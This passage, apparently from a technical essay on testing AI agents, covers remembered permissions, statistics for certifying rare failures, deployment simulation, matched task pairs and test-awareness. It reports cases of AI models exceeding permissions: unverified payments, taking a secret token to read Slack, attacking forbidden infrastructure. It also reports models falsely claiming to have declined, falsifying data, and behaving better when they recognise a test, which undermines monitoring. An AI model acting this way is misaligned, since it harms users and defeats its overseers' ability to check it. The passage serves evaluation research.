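| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The scores have hardly changed across these models, and the first two columns leave little room for improvement. The scores don't measure how often the models asked when the policy didn't require it, which a developer who loosens the policy would also want to know.

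A trainer can teach a model to follow such policies by varying the policy while keeping the task the same. One version requires the agent to ask before sending an email, and another lets it send the email without asking. A model that always asks loses reward on half the tasks. Moon's results suggest that the policy should name specific actions, since a stated probability had little effect.

### Permission that spreads to serious tasks

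An agent can also learn from its users to ask too little. Many agents save notes about a user and load them in later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user lets the agent skip confirmation for a trivial chore and the agent remembers it.

The researchers gave agents 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me," and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a serious task, where an agent that inspected the situation would find a reason to ask the user first. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the serious tasks a median of 9.

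The table shows how often agents took the risky action without asking, averaged over 100 everyday tasks and 100 coding tasks. The middle column is for agents that received a transcript of the earlier session instead of their own note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
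| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In one case, a user let Sonnet 4.6 delete some benchmark results without checking. The model then wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." With this note loaded, it sent about $1.2 million in vendor payments to an unverified account in all ten simulated runs. Without the note, it asked about the account every time. The system prompt told it to be careful with irreversible actions in both conditions, but this general policy did not prevent the error.

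The user's permission was evidence about c, the cost of an interruption, but not about p or L. Even if a question annoyed this user as much as losing $100, asking would be worthwhile if the chance of losing the whole payment exceeded one in 12,000.

The notes also made the agent more likely to skip checks that would not have interrupted anyone. In coding tasks where it could run an optional safety check by itself, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check 66% of the time with the notes, compared with less than 1% without memory. A request to "prioritize speed here" had a similar effect, raising the figure to 72%.

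Rewriting the notes more narrowly would solve only part of the problem. The researchers rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, but even fairly narrow notes led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. Anthropic found a related error in its reviewing model, which often identified an action as dangerous but treated an earlier, narrower approval as permission for it.

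Liang and colleagues chose tasks that the earlier permission clearly didn't cover, so their rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They suggest that notes record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, and that software ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They did not test either remedy. A trainer could also load the same note in two matched tasks, one that involves deleting a scratch file and one that involves paying a new account, and reward the agent for acting without asking only when it deletes the file.

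## Testing a behavior that is seldom needed

Suppose an agent has learned to confirm before it deletes a user's folder and to delete its own scratch files without asking. The developer still has to find out whether the agent will keep doing this in ordinary use, where wrong paths are rare and most sessions would look the same with or without the habit.

### How many clean episodes are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction r of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent ones is (1 − r)^n. A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

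(1 − r)^n = 0.05, or approximately r = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean episodes the failure rate is probably below 1%. To certify a rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean episodes.

A good agent can fail this test through bad luck. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but longer:

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed to certify 1 in 10,000 | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
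|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

Ordinary deletions are an inefficient way to collect this evidence. If one path in 100 is wrong, a tester needs about 30,000 deletions to get 300 wrong paths, and only those 300 test whether the agent catches the error. The tester can construct 300 wrong paths instead. If the agent catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of wrong paths, or fewer than one lost folder in 10,000 deletions.

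That calculation assumes that the constructed paths resemble the ones users run into. The deployed failure rate is a sum over every kind of hard state:

deployed rate = Σ (how often the state occurs) × (how often the agent fails in it)

A constructed test measures only the second factor, and only for the states the tester thought of. Suppose the agent catches every kind of wrong path in the test, but one in ten real wrong paths is of a different kind, and the agent misses half of those. It then loses a folder in one of every 2,000 deletions, five times the rate the test seemed to guarantee.

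The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs are 10 scenarios repeated 30 times each, a record with no failures is strong evidence that the agent handles those 10, but the agent could still fail in as many as 26% of similar scenarios.

Constructed tests can also overstate the failure rate, since testers usually make them hard, as OpenAI did with its adversarial workplace tasks.

### Replaying real conversations

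OpenAI estimates the deployed rate by replaying past conversations with the new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
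2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehavior and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

Testing coding agents takes an extra step because their next response may involve hundreds of commands. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. A second language model therefore simulates the tools' outputs. It can consult the original session, run code in a copy of the project from that time, look up outputs of similar commands, and read from network services without changing anything.

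To check how realistic these replies were, the researchers showed a judge model the real continuation and the simulated one. Without such help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. OpenAI's later simulations were a little less convincing, with rates of 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

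OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) checked its forecasts for ordinary chat against what happened. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as about 15 or 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

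Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the method did not beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same. But among the 11 categories of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half, it beat that forecast in 8.

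### What the simulations found about Sol and Astra

Before releasing Sol, OpenAI replayed employees' coding sessions with both Sol and GPT-5.5 and graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

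In simulation, Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real sessions showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI published these results on July 9, 2026, noting that the absolute rates were still low. The next day, Shumer lost most of a home directory. The simulation had therefore detected the right tendency, but it could not predict how much damage outside users would suffer, because they work differently from OpenAI's employees and some had turned off the sandbox.

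OpenAI also did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much since making those forecasts that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates.

For Astra, OpenAI ran both models on the same 54,218 internal tasks:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
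| Tasks with a flag at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The difference in severe flags is too large to be chance, but the counts are so small that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. There were no severity-4 flags, so the rate of severity-4 cases is below about one in 18,000 tasks, if the monitor would have recognized such a case.

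Astra went looking for login credentials more often than Sol did, an exception that the average doesn't show. In one run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

Even 54,218 tasks are too few for testing the rarest hard states. If one task in 10,000 contains a wrong path, a set that size will contain only about five. OpenAI puts the limit for its chat experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterward, which is again importance weighting. In the folder example, a tester could restart most runs from just before a deletion.

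The simulation also stops after one response. It can show how often an agent asks a question, but not whether the answer helped.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Replayed sessions rarely reach a hard state, so testers still need to construct such states. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. In the other, a single change gives it a reason to refuse or ask. For example, a document's label might give its version as 2024 while the official registry lists 2025. Some of these reasons are visible in the request, and others appear only once the agent starts using its tools.

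An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. The researchers tested 17 models, not including Sol or Astra, and ran each task once. The first two rows show the models with the highest scores.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
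| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models score almost the same but would suit different users. Suppose one task in 100 calls for holding back. Because Opus fails more of the other 99, it would be the better choice only if a wrong action did more than about 100 times as much harm as an unfinished task.

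Models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. They were much better at noticing a missing tool than a disagreement between two sources. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared partway through a task, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's reply and went ahead anyway, so more checking would not have helped.

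In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it went ahead and then claimed to have declined. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 transferred $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying the payment was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

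A rater who read only the final message would have counted all 115 as successes. Liu and colleagues also had a program search the tool log for the forbidden action, and this caught 98 of them. The other 17 were in tasks that asked only for information, so there was no forbidden action to find.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Some methods try to estimate a failure rate without waiting for a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model's answers to the same request vary. A request that gets a safe answer once may still have a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one. A tester can measure this chance by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a particular text.

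The researchers look at the riskiest requests in a sample and how their risk grows with the size of the sample. If P is the chance that the riskiest request produces the behavior, they found that −ln P tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance:

| Requests | −ln P | P |
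|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The researchers used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 such requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from observing an agent at work.

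A tester could apply this to deletions by stopping an agent just before each of 1,000 deletions and sampling many continuations. If the chance of deleting without a check is rising among the worst cases, the forecast shows the risk before any folder is lost. But each forecast rests on the ten riskiest cases in the sample, so it can change a lot from one sample to the next. It also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the sample. If no machine in the sample has two folders with the same name, the forecast can't account for mistakes caused by duplicate names.

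Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much smaller models and much rarer events. They compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. One searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for the search with importance weights. The other extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. The search method was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton also point out that a trainer could try to lower the estimate directly, which would extend adversarial training to failures that nobody has yet found.

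*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the search often finds no trigger for events with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It then gives an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. The paper's alternative method splits a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If six stages each have a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance. The method looks for these stages among the model's internal numbers instead of among possible texts.

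The new method was usually more accurate when the researchers penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better, so a developer worried about lost databases might reasonably prefer it. But these experiments used models with one, two or four layers and predicted a single word, so developers can't yet use either method to certify an agent.

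### Models that recognize tests

Another problem with all constructed tests is that the agent may realize it is in one. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own runs into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of runs from standard tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labeled only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones.

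OpenAI also uses another model to look for what it calls metagaming, in which a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This occurred in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations and in 62–76% of its runs on tests of scheming and cheating.

Metagaming also appears during training. OpenAI reports a slight upward trend over Sol's training, with large differences between sets of tasks, and a slight increase over Astra's training, from 7.1% to 12.6% overall. A model can therefore learn to be careful when someone seems to be grading it, which is not the habit the trainer wanted.

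An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent catches users' wrong paths 99% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 80% when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognizes 95% of constructed scenarios as tests, it will score 98%. If it mistakes only 5% of real sessions for tests, it will catch 81% of wrong paths in real use and lose about ten times as many folders as you would expect from its score.

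An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines such cases, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The UK AI Security Institute raises the same concern about Astra, which often speculated that the institute's scenarios were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in them.

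Constructed scenarios could encourage this mistake, because an agent trained on thousands of fake companies learns to assume that every company is fake. A trainer should therefore penalize a destructive action even when the agent has correctly guessed that nothing real is at stake.

The trainer can also build matched pairs of tasks in which both sets of instructions describe a simulation. In one, everything the agent sees fits that description. In the other, a supposedly fake server returns what look like a real company's customer records, and the agent should stop and report it. The trainer has to fake these records, so an agent that is good at spotting fakes may still learn the wrong lesson. Replaying real sessions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which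 came from a mix of models.

### The dispute over Astra's scores

OpenAI presented Astra as better aligned than Sol, and critics soon questioned whether the test results supported this. Much of the argument concerned a test of very difficult hacking tasks, where OpenAI had planted a tempting shortcut through infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

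The critics found that zero suspicious because Astra's misbehavior had disappeared where it was most blatant and most likely to be caught, but had only halved in the replayed coding sessions, where it is less clear what counts as misbehavior. One would expect this pattern if Astra had learned which actions get caught, or if OpenAI had trained away particular behaviors without removing their cause. In about half of the runs with the planted shortcut, Astra mentioned in its reasoning how its work might be graded.

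Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra's reasoning also tends to be shorter and to reveal less. This affects the comparison on 54,218 tasks because the monitor judged misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning. If it was less than half as likely to catch severe misbehavior by Astra as by Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often.

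Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, was also cautious about its results. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41–51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

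On September 9, 2026, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account. It said it had written several of the tests after Astra finished training and had not built training scenarios to match the planted shortcut. Astra's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and OpenAI regards the test as a check on whether that training carries over to situations it did not cover. It added that seeing no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

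OpenAI also narrowed what it claims to measure. It now refers to "verbalized" metagaming, since a monitor can find only what the model writes down. It uses a separate term, "oversight gaming", for cases where the model seems to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

The replayed coding sessions are the best evidence that Astra really improved. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. A model can recognize a test without writing it down, so this doesn't fully resolve the critics' objection, but it makes it likely that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in work like that of OpenAI's employees. The sessions provide much less evidence of why, and the reason matters for situations unlike any in the tests.

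A developer can avoid part of this dispute by grading what the agent did. For example, the developer can check whether the agent deleted a folder, regardless of how openly it reasoned about doing so.

### A test plan

Before training starts, the developer should set aside whole types of scenario for testing, not just some examples of each. An agent trained on scenarios with wrong folders could be tested on wrong virtual machines and misaddressed emails. GPT-5.3-Codex shows why this is necessary: it learned to respect users' conflicting edits but still damaged their work in long cleanups. For each type, about 300 different cases without a failure would indicate a miss rate below 1%.

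Each case should be half of a matched pair, so that the developer can measure both kinds of error and combine them using natural frequencies. Suppose the agent misses 2% of wrong paths and asks needlessly about 10% of right ones. With the usual figures, the average loss per deletion is

0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 0.98 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.31 minutes

The three terms are lost folders, useful questions and needless questions. Always confirming would take 1 minute per deletion, and never confirming would lose 10. A program should grade these runs from the tool log and the state of the disk, then compare the result with the agent's final message to catch runs where the agent falsely says it declined.

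Next, the developer can replay real sessions with the old and new models, starting mostly from points just before a deletion, message or payment. Weighting the results to correct for this choice of starting points gives a forecast for ordinary use. The developer should record the forecast before release and report how often a judge could tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

The last stage is to release the agent to a small share of users and repeat the same measurements. If these users make 10,000 deletions a day and the agent loses a folder in one of every 2,000, the chance of at least one loss on the first day is 99%. Confirming that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes at least three days without a loss, plus the time users need to notice a missing folder. The developer should also keep counting users' refusals as wrong paths. Any new kind of failure can go into the next round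 of training, but it can then no longer serve as a fair test, so the developer has to hold out another kind instead.
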